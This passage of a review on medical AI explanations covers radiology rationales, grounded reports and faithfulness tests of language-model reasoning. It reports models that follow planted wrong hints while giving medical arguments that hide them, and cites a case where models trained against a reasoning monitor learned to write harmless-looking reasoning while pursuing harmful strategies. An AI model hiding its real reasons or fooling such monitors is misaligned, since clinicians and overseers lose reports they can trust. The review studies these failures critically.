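The generator can also produce anatomy that does not exist, so researchers usually ask specialists whether the images look real. In 2025, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* did this for retinal images made with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps until an image appears. At each step, gradients from a disease classifier steer the image towards the target diagnosis. To turn a healthy retina into a diseased one, the method adds lesions but keeps the patient's pattern of blood vessels. Ophthalmologists and AI researchers graded the images, and the paper reports that experts found them realistic.

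The steering used robust classifiers, which are trained to resist tiny changes to the image. This training helps prevent the invisible noise that scored best in the earlier table. If a hospital uses an ordinary classifier, images made this way may explain the robust classifier instead, so a developer would have to confirm that the hospital's classifier responds to the same changes.

An image can also look real without being medically possible. *When expertise fails* studies how well people with different levels of dermatological experience recognise AI-generated images of vitiligo. It makes this distinction and cites a review that found no standard tests of whether synthetic medical images are biologically valid or only look plausible.

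*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) constructs counterfactuals from real images instead of training a new generator. It builds a library of the training-image regions that account for positive outputs and uses these regions to make each counterfactual. The paper compares this approach with GANterfactual, the diffusion method MoPaDi, and simply pasting in the relevant region from the most similar positive image. A pasted region shows real tissue, but it may not fit its new surroundings. For example, an opacity copied from one chest could run across the border of the heart in another.

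## Written rationales learned from clinicians' reports

Radiologists already explain their conclusions in writing. A sentence such as "Opacity at the right lung base, concerning for pneumonia" names a diagnosis and the evidence for it, in words that other doctors use. Hospitals hold large archives of their reports, so a developer can train a model to write similar sentences without paying anyone to label findings or outline lesions.

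### Turning reports into training examples

In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) built MIMIC-NLE, the first large collection of explanatory sentences for medical images. They started with the 227,827 reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public chest X-ray database. Most sentences in a report explain nothing ("Heart size is normal"), so the team needed rules to find those that link a diagnosis to its evidence.

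The researchers first ran CheXbert, a program that detects 14 findings in clinical text and marks each as positive, uncertain or negative. They also searched for phrases that tend to introduce an explanation, such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for". It was harder to decide which finding was the evidence and which was the diagnosis. If a sentence mentions consolidation and pneumonia, the consolidation is almost certainly evidence for the pneumonia. If it mentions consolidation and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), the consolidation may be evidence for the atelectasis, or both may be possible readings of the same pale area.

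With a radiologist's help, they drew a graph of the pairs whose direction is usually clear. They then inspected 121 combinations of findings and wrote 12 rules. Any sentence that mentions consolidation with pneumonia counts as an explanation, but a sentence with a rarer pair counts only if it also contains one of the phrases.

| Step | Sentences left |
|---|---|
| Take the descriptive sections of all reports | 1,383,533 |
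| Drop sentences with anonymised data | 1,304,465 |
| Drop patient history, recommendations and scan technique | 1,007,002 |
| Apply the 12 rules | 43,612 |
| Drop duplicates | 39,094 |
| Drop cases without a frontal X-ray | 38,003 |

Fewer than 3 per cent of the sentences were kept. One of the researchers checked 100 of those kept and found that 92 used the detected evidence to explain the detected diagnosis, which is good for an automatic method.

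The evidence varies little. In 77 per cent of the sentences, the only evidence CheXbert detected was "lung opacity", which the rules accept as support for all seven diagnoses in the collection. The sentences often add a location or size, but the finding does little to favour one diagnosis over another. In another 15 per cent, CheXbert detected no evidence. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, point out that some of these sentences contain none, such as "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema", which only restates the diagnosis.

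### A sentence written after the prediction

In the MIMIC-NLE models, as in the chest X-ray system from the first section, the sentence comes after the prediction. The image network computes features $h(x)$ from the X-ray $x$ and rates ten findings as negative, uncertain or positive, which gives the prediction $\hat{y}$. For each diagnosis $p$ that it rates uncertain or positive, the text generator $D$, or decoder, writes a sentence $e_p$:

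$$\hat{y} = f(h(x)), \qquad e_p = D(h(x), \hat{y}, p)$$

This order is called predict-then-explain. A developer could delete the decoder from the finished system and every prediction would stay the same.

The decoder learns to reproduce the radiologist's sentence. During training it receives the correct diagnosis from the report instead of the classifier's own, so it never trains on the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier later returns "pneumonia" for a patient who doesn't have it, the decoder receives that label and writes the kind of sentence that radiologists write about patients who do have pneumonia.

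The sentence can be unrelated to the prediction even when both are correct. Suppose the features record both the consolidation and the grain of mobile X-ray machines, but the classifier responds only to the grain. For the 67-year-old woman, the classifier returns 0.87 because of the grain, while the decoder uses the consolidation and writes "Consolidation in the right lower lobe, concerning for pneumonia". A radiologist would agree with that sentence, but if someone erased the consolidation and left the grain, the classifier would still return 0.87.

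As a partial safeguard, the design also uses errors in the sentence to adjust the image network during training, so the network's features have to contain the evidence that radiologists cite. This makes the evidence available to the classifier but doesn't force it to use that evidence. It also didn't reliably improve the predictions. The image network alone had an AUC of 0.652, and the three versions with a decoder scored 0.664, 0.646 and 0.625.

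A clinician rated the sentences for 50 X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The radiologists' own sentences averaged 3.20 and the best model's 2.90. Kayser and colleagues later tested this design with 85 doctors and medical students. The gap between the two averages is small, but the ratings measure only how well a sentence explains the diagnosis to a clinician, and the sentence about the woman's consolidation would have scored well.

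Rio-Torto and colleagues share Jacovi and Goldberg's concern about training on human-written explanations. They add that the problem is clear when the model's prediction is wrong, because its reasons must then differ from a radiologist's. Their system, WeNLEX, needs only five sentences per diagnosis, as examples of style. Another network turns each generated explanation back into an image. Training rewards explanations whose images make the classifier respond as it did to the original X-ray, on the theory that a faithful explanation should contain enough information to reproduce that response.

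This idea is clever, but the network that makes the image receives a list of 768 numbers representing the sentence, not the words themselves. The list may encode information that the words leave out, much as a concept score can encode more than whether a finding is present.

To test faithfulness, Rio-Torto and colleagues had a vision-language model draw boxes around the area each sentence described. They then hid those areas and counted how often the classifier changed its answer. The answer changed for 91.5 per cent of WeNLEX's sentences with a fixed classifier, and for 95.7 per cent when they trained the classifier and the explanations together. Theconventional model, trained on radiologists' sentences, scored higher, at 97.6 per cent.

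The test probably doesn't distinguish good sentences from bad, so the conventional sentences' higher score is weak evidence that they were more faithful. Every version scored above 91 per cent, including an early one that rarely cited the findings the classifier had predicted. The classifier might change its answer whichever part of the film is hidden, and hiding boxes of the same size elsewhere would show whether it does.

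### Writing the evidence first

The alternative order is explain-then-predict, which Kayser and colleagues trace to work by Camburu and others in 2018. In its strictest form, the model writes the evidence from the image and then computes the diagnosis from the text alone:

$$e = D(x), \qquad \hat{y} = C(e)$$

This design is a concept bottleneck that uses free text instead of a fixed list of concepts, so a film's grain can affect the result only by changing the text. That could happen if, for example, the model learned to write "consolidation" for films from mobile machines and "opacity" for the rest. As with an incomplete list of concepts, the result can't reflect anything the text omits.

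Most newer systems use a looser form, in which the model keeps access to the image while it writes its conclusion, so the evidence can influence the conclusion but doesn't have to. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this type called ARIVE. The model writes the coordinates of an anatomical region, such as the outline of the heart. The software crops that region from the X-ray and feeds it back to the model, which writes an interpretation and then either requests another region or moves on to the report.

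To train the model, the researchers needed examples of radiologists reasoning region by region, which don't exist in bulk. So they had a language model rewrite 159,416 MIMIC-CXR reports as step-by-step inspections, in a standard order from medical devices and airways to bones. They then added bounding boxes from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset that marks 29 anatomical regions on the same X-rays.

Another language model rated 95.8 per cent of the 597 claims in the final reports for 100 test cases as fully supported by the preceding text. This strong agreement can help readers trace errors. In one case, ARIVE's report wrongly described a mildly enlarged heart, and a reader could trace the error to an earlier step and look at the region displayed with it. But agreement doesn't establish that the report depends on the earlier text, since ARIVE could derive both from the image. A direct test would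 be to alter one interpretation midway and check whether the report changes with it.

Writing the evidence first did not by itself improve the reports. A model trained only to write reports scored 0.335 on a measure that weighs correct findings against clinically significant errors. Adding written reasoning lowered the score to 0.314, and adding the cropped regions raised it to 0.320. It rose to 0.360 only after further training that rewarded correct regions and findings. The comparison doesn't include a report-only model with similar extra training, so the gain may have little to do with the reasoning.

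A radiologist also checked the 100 reports twice, two weeks apart, and found errors in 8 without the reasoning and in 11 with it. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The reading with the reasoning always came second, so the second look or the extra time, rather than the reasoning, could explain why errors were found in three more reports.

### Reports with boxes

In grounded report generation, the model links each finding in its report to a place on the image. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines a grounded report as a list of sentences that each describe at most one finding, with boxes where the finding has a location. "No pneumothorax" gets no box, and neither does a diffuse opacity.

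Their model, MAIRA-2, takes a frontal chest X-ray and, where available, a side view, the previous frontal X-ray and its report. It also takes the Indication (why the doctor ordered the X-ray), Technique and Comparison (which earlier images the radiologist consulted) sections of the current report. The model then writes a sentence, followed by the corners of any boxes as positions on a 100×100 grid. The coordinates are extra items in the language model's vocabulary, so the model produces a box the same way it produces a word.

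The training data had 510,848 examples, of which 72,226 included boxes. Of those, 3,183 came from PadChest-GR, a public dataset, and the rest came from private US hospital data. *Step-CoT* describes how its developers split existing reports into sentences and translated them into English before radiologists removed poor studies and drew the boxes.

Bannur and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the radiologist's report supported each generated sentence, and whether the generated report supported each of the radiologist's sentences. They counted a sentence's boxes as correct if at least half their area lay inside the radiologist's boxes for the matching finding. GR-Bench is their private test set.

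| Measure | GR-Bench | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences with support in the radiologist's report | over 70% | 56% |
| Radiologist's sentences covered by the generated report | over 70% | 51% |
| Correct boxed sentences whose boxes are also correct | 69% | 80% |
| All boxed sentences with both text and boxes correct | 34% | 37% |

The last two rows also give the share $q$ of boxed sentences whose text was correct. On GR-Bench, $0.69q = 0.34$, so $q$ is about 0.49. On PadChest-GR it is about 0.46. The radiologist's report therefore supported only about half of the sentences with a box on an abnormality, which are the ones a doctor would most want to check. The overall figure for GR-Bench is higher because it includes sentences without boxes, many of which report that something is normal or absent.

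The measure is strict, since a sentence that correctly reports a collapsed lung but wrongly calls it improved counts as an error. A radiologist who reviewed 20 of the GR-Bench reports was more lenient, accepting 123 of 135 sentences unchanged. Most of the errors were omissions, which boxes cannot show.

Progress since then has been uneven. In *CURE*, Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model using only public data. When the model was given a phrase to locate on PadChest-GR films, its boxes had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.453 with the radiologists' boxes, compared with 0.280 for MAIRA-2. When the models also had to write the report, the new model scored 0.265 and MAIRA-2 scored 0.256, a difference within the margin of error, and MAIRA-2 wrote the more accurate text.

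### What a box adds to a sentence

A box lets a doctor check the side and location of a finding, as a heatmap might, and the sentence describes what the doctor should see there. Bannur and colleagues suggest that boxes could also help non-radiologist clinicians, and even patients, read a report.

A box is weaker evidence about how the model arrived at the sentence. MAIRA-2 writes the coordinates after the words, so each box is a case of predict-then-explain. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) points out that a developer can also attach a separate box-drawing model to any existing report generator without further training. The result would look the same on the screen, although the second model has no information about how the first one worked.

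A correct box also doesn't show which feature inside it mattered, as with the grain and the consolidation. More accurate boxes don't guarantee more accurate findings, either. When Huang and colleagues removed one of the training rewards for an accurate report, the overlap between ARIVE's boxes and the correct regions rose from 0.474 to 0.493, but the accuracy of the reported findings (F1) fell from 0.505 to 0.463.

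ARIVE's boxes are more plausibly part of the process, because each one determines which crop the model receives next. But they enclose whole anatomical regions rather than lesions, and the model still has access to the full X-ray throughout. For either model, covering the boxed area in an occlusion test would show whether the sentence depends on it.

### What reports leave out

A radiologist writes a report for a colleague who knows the patient, and leaves out whatever that colleague doesn't need. A model trained on these reports learns their medical content, but also learns to leave out the same kinds of information.

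Reports omit normal findings more often than anything else. Few radiologists mention a collarbone unless something is wrong with it, and the boxes in training data mainly mark abnormal findings. Messina and colleagues prompted MAIRA-2 to locate and describe the left collarbone on 300 X-rays, and 59 per cent of its descriptions included an abnormality that was not in the radiologist's report. The test was somewhat unfair because MAIRA-2 had not been trained to describe a named region. For their own model, CURE, which was trained on descriptions of both normal and abnormal regions, the figure was only 1 per cent.

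The remedy did not work for the heart, where CURE described unsupported abnormalities on 26 per cent of films, compared with 2 per cent for MAIRA-2. Messina and colleagues judged the descriptions against the radiologists' reports, so some of these abnormalities may be real findings that the radiologist didn't think worth mentioning.

MIMIC-NLE contains no explanations of negative findings, because Kayser and colleagues reasoned that these findings rarely need a case-specific explanation. A model trained on it can explain why a film suggests pneumonia, but it was trained on no examples of why a film doesn't, so it can't supply evidence against a diagnosis.

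Models trained on radiologists' reports can also learn to mention earlier scans they were not given. In the MIMIC-CXR test cases with an earlier X-ray, about 92 per cent of the radiologists' reports mention a comparison. When Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without earlier X-rays or the Comparison section, it still wrote comparisons in roughly three quarters of its reports. If such a model writes "The effusion has not changed", the comparison is made up, even if it happens to be true.

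One remedy is to delete the comparisons from the training data. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes CXR-PRO, a set of 374,139 MIMIC-CXR reports without references to earlier reports. The MIMIC-NLE filter likewise dropped sentences with words such as "previous" and "change", but its list did not include "again", and some comparisons remained. The clinician who rated the sentences couldn't verify these comparisons from a single film, which partly explains why even the radiologists' own sentences averaged only 3.20. Deleting comparisons also removes some of the best reasons in a report.

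Giving the model the earlier X-ray keeps those reasons. The full MAIRA-2 learned to associate comparisons with having an earlier X-ray, and wrote far fewer when there was none. The same approach worked for the side view. A version trained without side views mentioned them in about 36 per cent of reports, while the version trained with them did so in only 5 per cent when the view was missing.

Hedging is harder to fix. The phrases that identify explanations in MIMIC-NLE include "suggest", "may represent" and "concerning for", and 4,773 of its sentences offer both atelectasis and pneumonia as possible diagnoses. A radiologist may hedge because the film is unclear, because another test will settle the diagnosis, or out of habit. A model trained on these sentences reproduces the hedged wording but not any uncertainty that led the radiologist to use it.

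The MIMIC-NLE classifier passes its "uncertain" ratings to the decoder, so the hedging in the rationale is tied to the prediction. But in the training data, "uncertain" means that the radiologist hedged. The classifier can therefore assign a high probability to "uncertain" because a film resembles those radiologists hedge about, and a doctor who reads "may represent pneumonia" could easily think the model has low confidence. A well-tested probability score would be more informative to the doctor than the verb.

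Finally, radiologists often leave the referral note out of their written reasoning. The same pale patch may be pneumonia in a patient with a fever and atelectasis in one who has just had surgery, but the radiologist's sentence may mention only the patch. A model that receives only the image has to learn a diagnosis that the image doesn't fully determine. Its sentence will then present the patch as sufficient evidence, because the radiologist's did.

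The note also affects which findings a radiologist reports as absent, since a doctor who asks about a collapsed lung expects an answer either way. PadChest-GR has no Indication sections, and Bannur and colleagues suspect this is why MAIRA-2 missed more of the radiologists' sentences on that dataset.

Giving the model the note helps with both problems, but the model can then take its answer from the note. Bannur and colleagues found signs that MAIRA-2 used shortcuts in the report sections it received instead of fully using the additional images. Huang and colleagues give an example from Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model they compared with ARIVE. The note said the patient had inhaled food or fluid, and the model described the opacity at the base of the left lung as much worse than before and probably aspiration pneumonia. The radiologist had described it as unchanged and probably chronic atelectasis.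 Running the model again with a different patient's note would show how much of its description comes from the image.

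## Step-by-step reasoning written by large language models

ARIVE, the chest X-ray model that inspects one region at a time, writes its reasoning before its report. Large language models can do something similar for almost any clinical question. Given a note about a patient with fever and a cough, a model may list the findings and several possible diagnoses, rule some out and choose one. This text, called a chain of thought, can include most of what clinicians asked for in interviews, such as the alternatives and the evidence against the answer. It also reads like a colleague's account of a decision, so a doctor could easily mistake it for one.

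### How developers obtain the reasoning

The simplest way to get step-by-step reasoning from a model is to ask for it. A diagnostic prompt might tell the model to list the abnormal findings, propose several possible diagnoses, weigh the evidence for each and then answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, told the medical models they tested to reason like a board-certified physician. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked for at most five steps, each with a short reason and an exact quotation from the question. Such prompts determine the form of the text. A model told to list alternative diagnoses will do so whether or not comparing them affected its answer.

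Developers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a smaller set of cases with worked reasoning, written by experts or, more cheaply, by a larger model. This training raises the probability of each word in an example given the words before it, so the model learns to write like the examples. MIMIC-NLE's text generator learned from radiologists' sentences in the same way. In both cases, the model may give the expert's reasons rather than its own.

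The third method, reinforcement learning, needs only questions with known answers. The model writes many attempts at each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. If $c$ is the reasoning and $y$ the answer to question $x$, training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,y)\,\sim\,p(\cdot\,|\,x)}\big[\,r(y)\,\big]$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known general model that learned to reason largely in this way, and HuatuoGPT-o1 is a medical model whose developers trained it on problems with checkable answers.

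Some commercial models write long reasoning that the user never sees, and then write a reply. If the user asks for an explanation, the one in the reply may be separate from that reasoning and written after the model had worked out its answer.

### What the training rewards

The formula for $J$ contains the reasoning $c$, but the reward depends only on the answer $y$. Two reasoning texts that lead to the same correct answer therefore get the same reward, even if one of them misrepresents how the model reached it. Developers may also reward text that people like, which can make this problem worse.

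Suppose the referral note for the 67-year-old woman says that her family doctor suspects pneumonia, and the model simply adopts that suspicion. Readers score the reasoning from 0 to 1, and the developer adds half of their score to the reward for a correct answer:

| Reasoning text | Correct answer | Readers' score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The referring doctor suspects pneumonia." | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
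| "Fever, cough and crackles suggest pneumonia." | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 |

Only the first text is faithful, but training will favour the second because the reward doesn't measure faithfulness and readers can't tell whether a text is faithful by reading it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a case in which researchers included a check of the reasoning text in the models' reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still pursuing the harmful strategies the check was meant to catch.

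Working through a hard problem in writing can help a model solve it, so training for correct answers favors useful text, but that text need not be accurate. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as dots, before answering. In other experiments they cite, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the content of the text.

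Reasoning training can still make a model's explanations somewhat more transparent. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints in its prompt 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked this training.

### Three commercial models and 100 exam questions

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a public dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The companies do not release these models' internal values, so the researchers could only change the input and observe the output.

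In the first test, each model answered a question and quoted the evidence for each step of its reasoning. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with the word REDACTED and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the step as causal.

| Result (%) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the original questions | 92 | 86 | 89 |
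| Steps whose redaction changed the answer | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Redactions that spoiled a correct answer | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Redactions that corrected a wrong answer | 31 | 14 | 22 |

Removing the evidence for a cited step therefore made no difference about nine times in ten. Afolabi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the reasoning often did not affect the answer. However, they edited only the question, so their test measures whether the model needed a particular piece of evidence, not whether it used the reasoning it wrote.

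A model can also use evidence it doesn't need. One question describes a baby with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large pockets of microbes. These suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. Suppose a model gives the infections 1 point, the colouring 2 and the blood cells 3, and makes the diagnosis at 2 points or more. It uses all three clues, but removing any one leaves at least 3 points and the same diagnosis. By the researchers' measure, none of the steps would be causal.

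The redactions also left some of the evidence in place. In this question, the researchers removed the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections" but kept the next sentence, which described the baby's several hospital stays with bacterial infections. The figure of about 10 per cent measures how often a single quotation was indispensable, and it probably understates how much of the cited evidence the models used.

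Removing steps harmed more answers than it improved. Afolabi and colleagues state the opposite, which would suggest that the reasoning was useless, but they misread the last two rows of the table. For ChatGPT-5, the 31 per cent applies to only eight wrong answers and the 5 per cent to 92 correct ones, so a redaction corrected about 2.5 answers on average and spoiled about 4.6. Accuracy fell by about two points for ChatGPT-5 and five for Gemini. For Claude, the published text gives a fall of one point and the results table gives eight, and the rates above fit the larger figure.

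### Wrong hints

The most worrying result came from a simpler test, which added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the suggested answer in 74 per cent of cases, Claude in 80 and Gemini in 85. Accuracy fell to 26, 20 and 13 per cent, respectively.

Claude mentioned the wrong hint in 51 per cent of its explanations, while the other two models never did. A doctor reading those two models' explanations would find medical arguments for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. Claude followed the hint in about 80 per cent of cases, whether or not it mentioned it.

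Some of this behaviour may be obedience, because the line states as fact which answer is correct. The prompt also limited the explanation to between two and four sentences, and the program that looked for acknowledgements recognised only certain phrases containing the word "hint", so it would have missed an explanation that said "as you indicated". These details might explain some missing acknowledgements, but they don't explain why the models abandoned so many answers they had got right without the hint.

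Similar hints occur in hospitals, where a referral note often includes a suspected diagnosis. A doctor who consults a model usually wants an independent opinion on that diagnosis. If the model just repeats it and adds medical reasons, the doctor will appear to have two independent opinions but will really have only one.

A subtler cue had almost no effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, followed by a question whose correct answer was not B. The models chose B in only 1 or 2 per cent of cases. Since the cue had almost no influence that the explanations could have left out, this result provides little evidence about whether they were faithful.

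### How physicians and laypeople rated the answers

In the last part of the study, the models answered 30 medical questions posted on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

On average, the physicians rated ChatGPT-5 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. Completeness scores differed more, at 4.19 for ChatGPT-5, 3.24 for Claude and 2.98 for Gemini. Laypeople ranked the models in the opposite order for ease of understanding, with Gemini at 4.20, Claude at 4.03 and ChatGPT-5 at 3.83. They rated ChatGPT-5 (3.98) and Claude (3.91) about equally trustworthy, although the physicians saw a clear difference in quality.

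Laypeople did notice some differences, as they rated ChatGPT-5's advice much easier to act on. The researchers had also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have made them somewhat less complete.

Afolabi and colleagues present the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians rated properties such as accuracy, urgency and potential harm. These properties concern medical soundness, which needs its own scoring methods. The models had also been told to answer concisely, so many replies may have contained little reasoning to assess.

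### An audit with 30 kinds of edit

Xu and colleagues tested 14 language models on four sets of medical questions and collected about 364,000 pieces of reasoning. They made 30 kinds of edit, 13 to the questions and 17 to the reasoning. Unlike Afolabi and colleagues, they could check whether the reasoning changed as well as the answer, at least for the 11 models whose text they had stored.

Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model, a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Its reasoning discussed the acute illness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, its reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and it chose acetazolamide again.

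The answer alone would not show whether a model had reasoned well or ignored the edit, because the same drug might still be the best of the four options. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and did not agree on a clearly different correct answer for any of them. For 98.5 per cent, both judged the original answer still correct or at least defensible, so a careful doctor would often keep it.

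The researchers therefore recorded whether the new reasoning reflected the edit. The table covers 10,615 edits that changed age or sex, the severity of an illness, or whether a symptom was present.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registers the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues use the 72.9 per cent as their main measure of reasoning that does not reflect the question. Their program searched the text for the new word, so it could miss paraphrases. They therefore had a language model judge whether the reasoning used the edit, which gave almost the same figure, 74.3 per cent.

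The figure still combines two kinds of case. In the mountain sickness example, the reasoning contradicts the question, which is clearly a failure. But if a patient's age changes from 45 to 75 and age has no bearing on the answer, the reasoning doesn't need to mention it. The clinicians found that most edits left the answer defensible, which suggests that many of the edited details were of this kind. It would help to know how often the reasoning had mentioned the original detail. If it mentioned the patient's age in only a tenth of cases before the edit, the same rate for the new age would be no surprise.

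The 16.6 per cent may be more troubling for a doctor, because the answer changed but the reasoning did not indicate that the edited detail played any part. The models changed their answers almost as often after harmless edits, so some of these changes are probably due to instability, which is also a concern. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, 10 of which both considered clinically harmful.

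The rate also differed widely between models, though it was 72.9 per cent overall. BioMistral-7B had the highest rate, 95.9 per cent, partly because it wrote too little to mention much. Meditron-7B had the lowest, 25.6 per cent, but only because its answers changed so often for no stated reason. Training for reasoning had mixed effects. The rate was 50.9 per cent for a small model that imitates DeepSeek-R1 and 79.5 per cent for HuatuoGPT-o1.

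### Edits to the reasoning itself

Xu and colleagues also cut the reasoning short, deleted steps, changed numbers, swapped the order of steps or inserted irrelevant sentences, and then let the model continue. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and for 11 of them accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points.

They conclude that the reasoning does not drive the answer. However, the question was still available to the model, so it could repair gaps in the reasoning. Many of the edits also left the argument intact. For example, the rule for changing numbers could pick the 2 in "Step 2". An unchanged answer therefore does not show that the reasoning was irrelevant, just as a doctor who lost a page of useful notes might still reach the same diagnosis.

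Having the model answer without any reasoning gives a more direct comparison. Across the nine ordinary open models, step-by-step prompting changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 points, and for Llama-3.1-8B it lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. This is good evidence that the small models usually did not need the reasoning on these questions, but a model may still use reasoning it does not need, just as it may use redundant clues.

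Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did. They test only whether reasoning is decorative.

### Why correct answers can seem less faithful

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a September 2026 study, tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model cited clinical concepts as reasons for its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3 per cent of the removals changed the answer. Symptoms were the least causal of the concepts cited.

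The share was 21.2 per cent when the original answer was correct and 39.8 per cent when it was wrong. The paper calls this a correctness paradox and suggests that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. Another possible explanation is that easy questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so models answer them correctly and still do so when one clue is removed. On a hard question, a model may be undecided between two answers, and a small edit can change which one it gives. The score rose with difficulty, which is consistent with this explanation, although only 23 questions counted as hard.

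Chance could also inflate the scores. When the researchers asked the same questions ten times without editing them, OpenBioLLM-8B gave its usual answer in 73 per cent of runs. If the removal tests involved the same randomness, its answer would change about 27 per cent of the time even without an edit. It changed in 28 per cent of the removal tests. MedGemma gave its usual answer in 96 per cent of the unedited runs, but its answer changed in 23 per cent of the removal tests, which is much harder to attribute to chance. A proper control would be to ask each unedited question again and subtract the changes that occur anyway.

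In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o mini diagnosed a newborn who had a heart defect and a cleft palate, and cited "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" among its five concepts. Both are conclusions, and neither term appears in the paper's summary of the case. The paper counts both as causal because the answer changed when the researchers removed them, but it is unclear what they removed.

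The paper also warns against relying on agreement between models. On average, two models gave the same answer to 81.2 per cent of questions but shared only 8.8 per cent of their cited concepts. The warning is sensible, but the low overlap may partly reflect wording, since "fever" and "raised temperature" may have counted as different concepts. When asked the same question twice, MedGemma shared only about 7 per cent of its concepts between answers, less than the 9.3 per cent it shared with another model, MiniMax-M2.5.

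### Changing a finding in a vision-language model's reasoning

A vision-language model can ignore its own reasoning, the image, or both. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which Moll and colleagues gave chest X-ray models misleading cues, such as a false radiologist's opinion or a box drawn on the film, and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned them. Text cues shifted the explanations more than image cues did, and a model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations.

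Bhowal and Mahanta edited the reasoning instead of the input. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on 1,000 questions each about X-rays and other scans. A language model changed exactly one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side of a lesion, and generated the answer that would be correct if the edited text were true. For example, if the question is "Is the mass on the right?" and the reasoning describes a mass in the right lung, changing "right" to "left" should change the answer from yes to no. This test is stricter than checking whether the answer changes at all, because the answer has to change in the way the edited text implies.

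When the edited text was presented as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 33.3 per cent of cases and MedGemma's in 55.9 per cent. When the text was inserted as though the model had just written it, and the model had to answer immediately, the figures rose to 73.5 per cent for LLaVA-Med and 61.6 per cent for MedGemma.

This result seems to contradict the audit by Xu and colleagues, but differences between the tests could explain the discrepancy. Bhowal and Mahanta chose edits that reversed a relevant fact and gave the model no opportunity to correct them. Their result shows that a chain of thought can affect the model's answer.

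This test still gives only partial evidence of faithfulness. If the question is whether a mass is present and the reasoning states that there is one, the model only has to copy the answer from its reasoning. The test also starts after the model has written its text, so it doesn't show what led the model to write "right lung". As in a concept bottleneck, the step from finding to answer may be faithful even if the step from image to finding relies on a shortcut.

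It is unclear whether a high score is medically desirable, because the film stayed the same and a good radiologist would look at it again and reject the altered sentence. Both models relied more on the text when the researchers replaced the film with a grey square, which suggests that the image normally limits the text's influence somewhat. Edits that changed which side a finding was on altered the answers least often.

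The supposed source of the text also mattered. When Bhowal and Mahanta presented identical text as LLaVA-Med's own earlier finding, the model adopted it in 16.0 per cent of cases, compared with 34.3 per cent when they labelled it simply as evidence. MedGemma did not show this effect, but it responded slightly differently to a note from a senior radiologist than to one from a medical student.

### Whether a chain of thought can be an explanation

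Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's output unless someone has verified it. They list four requirements: the steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the text must include every critical factor, and the reasoning should be sound. They are less strict about the last requirement, because a faithful account of a model that reasons badly will contain bad reasoning.

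Their main theoretical argument is that a transformer can pursue several routes to an answer at the same time, but a text has to present one step after another. Researchers who examined the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. It had learned to describe addition from human explanations but had learned a different method for doing it.

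A medical model might, for example, diagnose a case by its close resemblance to one in its training data, then write a textbook argument for the diagnosis. In the CheXplain study's terms, that argument is a justification, though it looks like an explanation. It could be medically sound and help a doctor check the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this use but warn that the same argument could hide a systematic error.

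Researchers sometimes mistake a chain of thought for a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. When GPT-4o classified 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought, it found that 21.7 per cent made a central claim that depended on the text being faithful. The share was 40 per cent in medicine, but that is only 14 of 35 papers.

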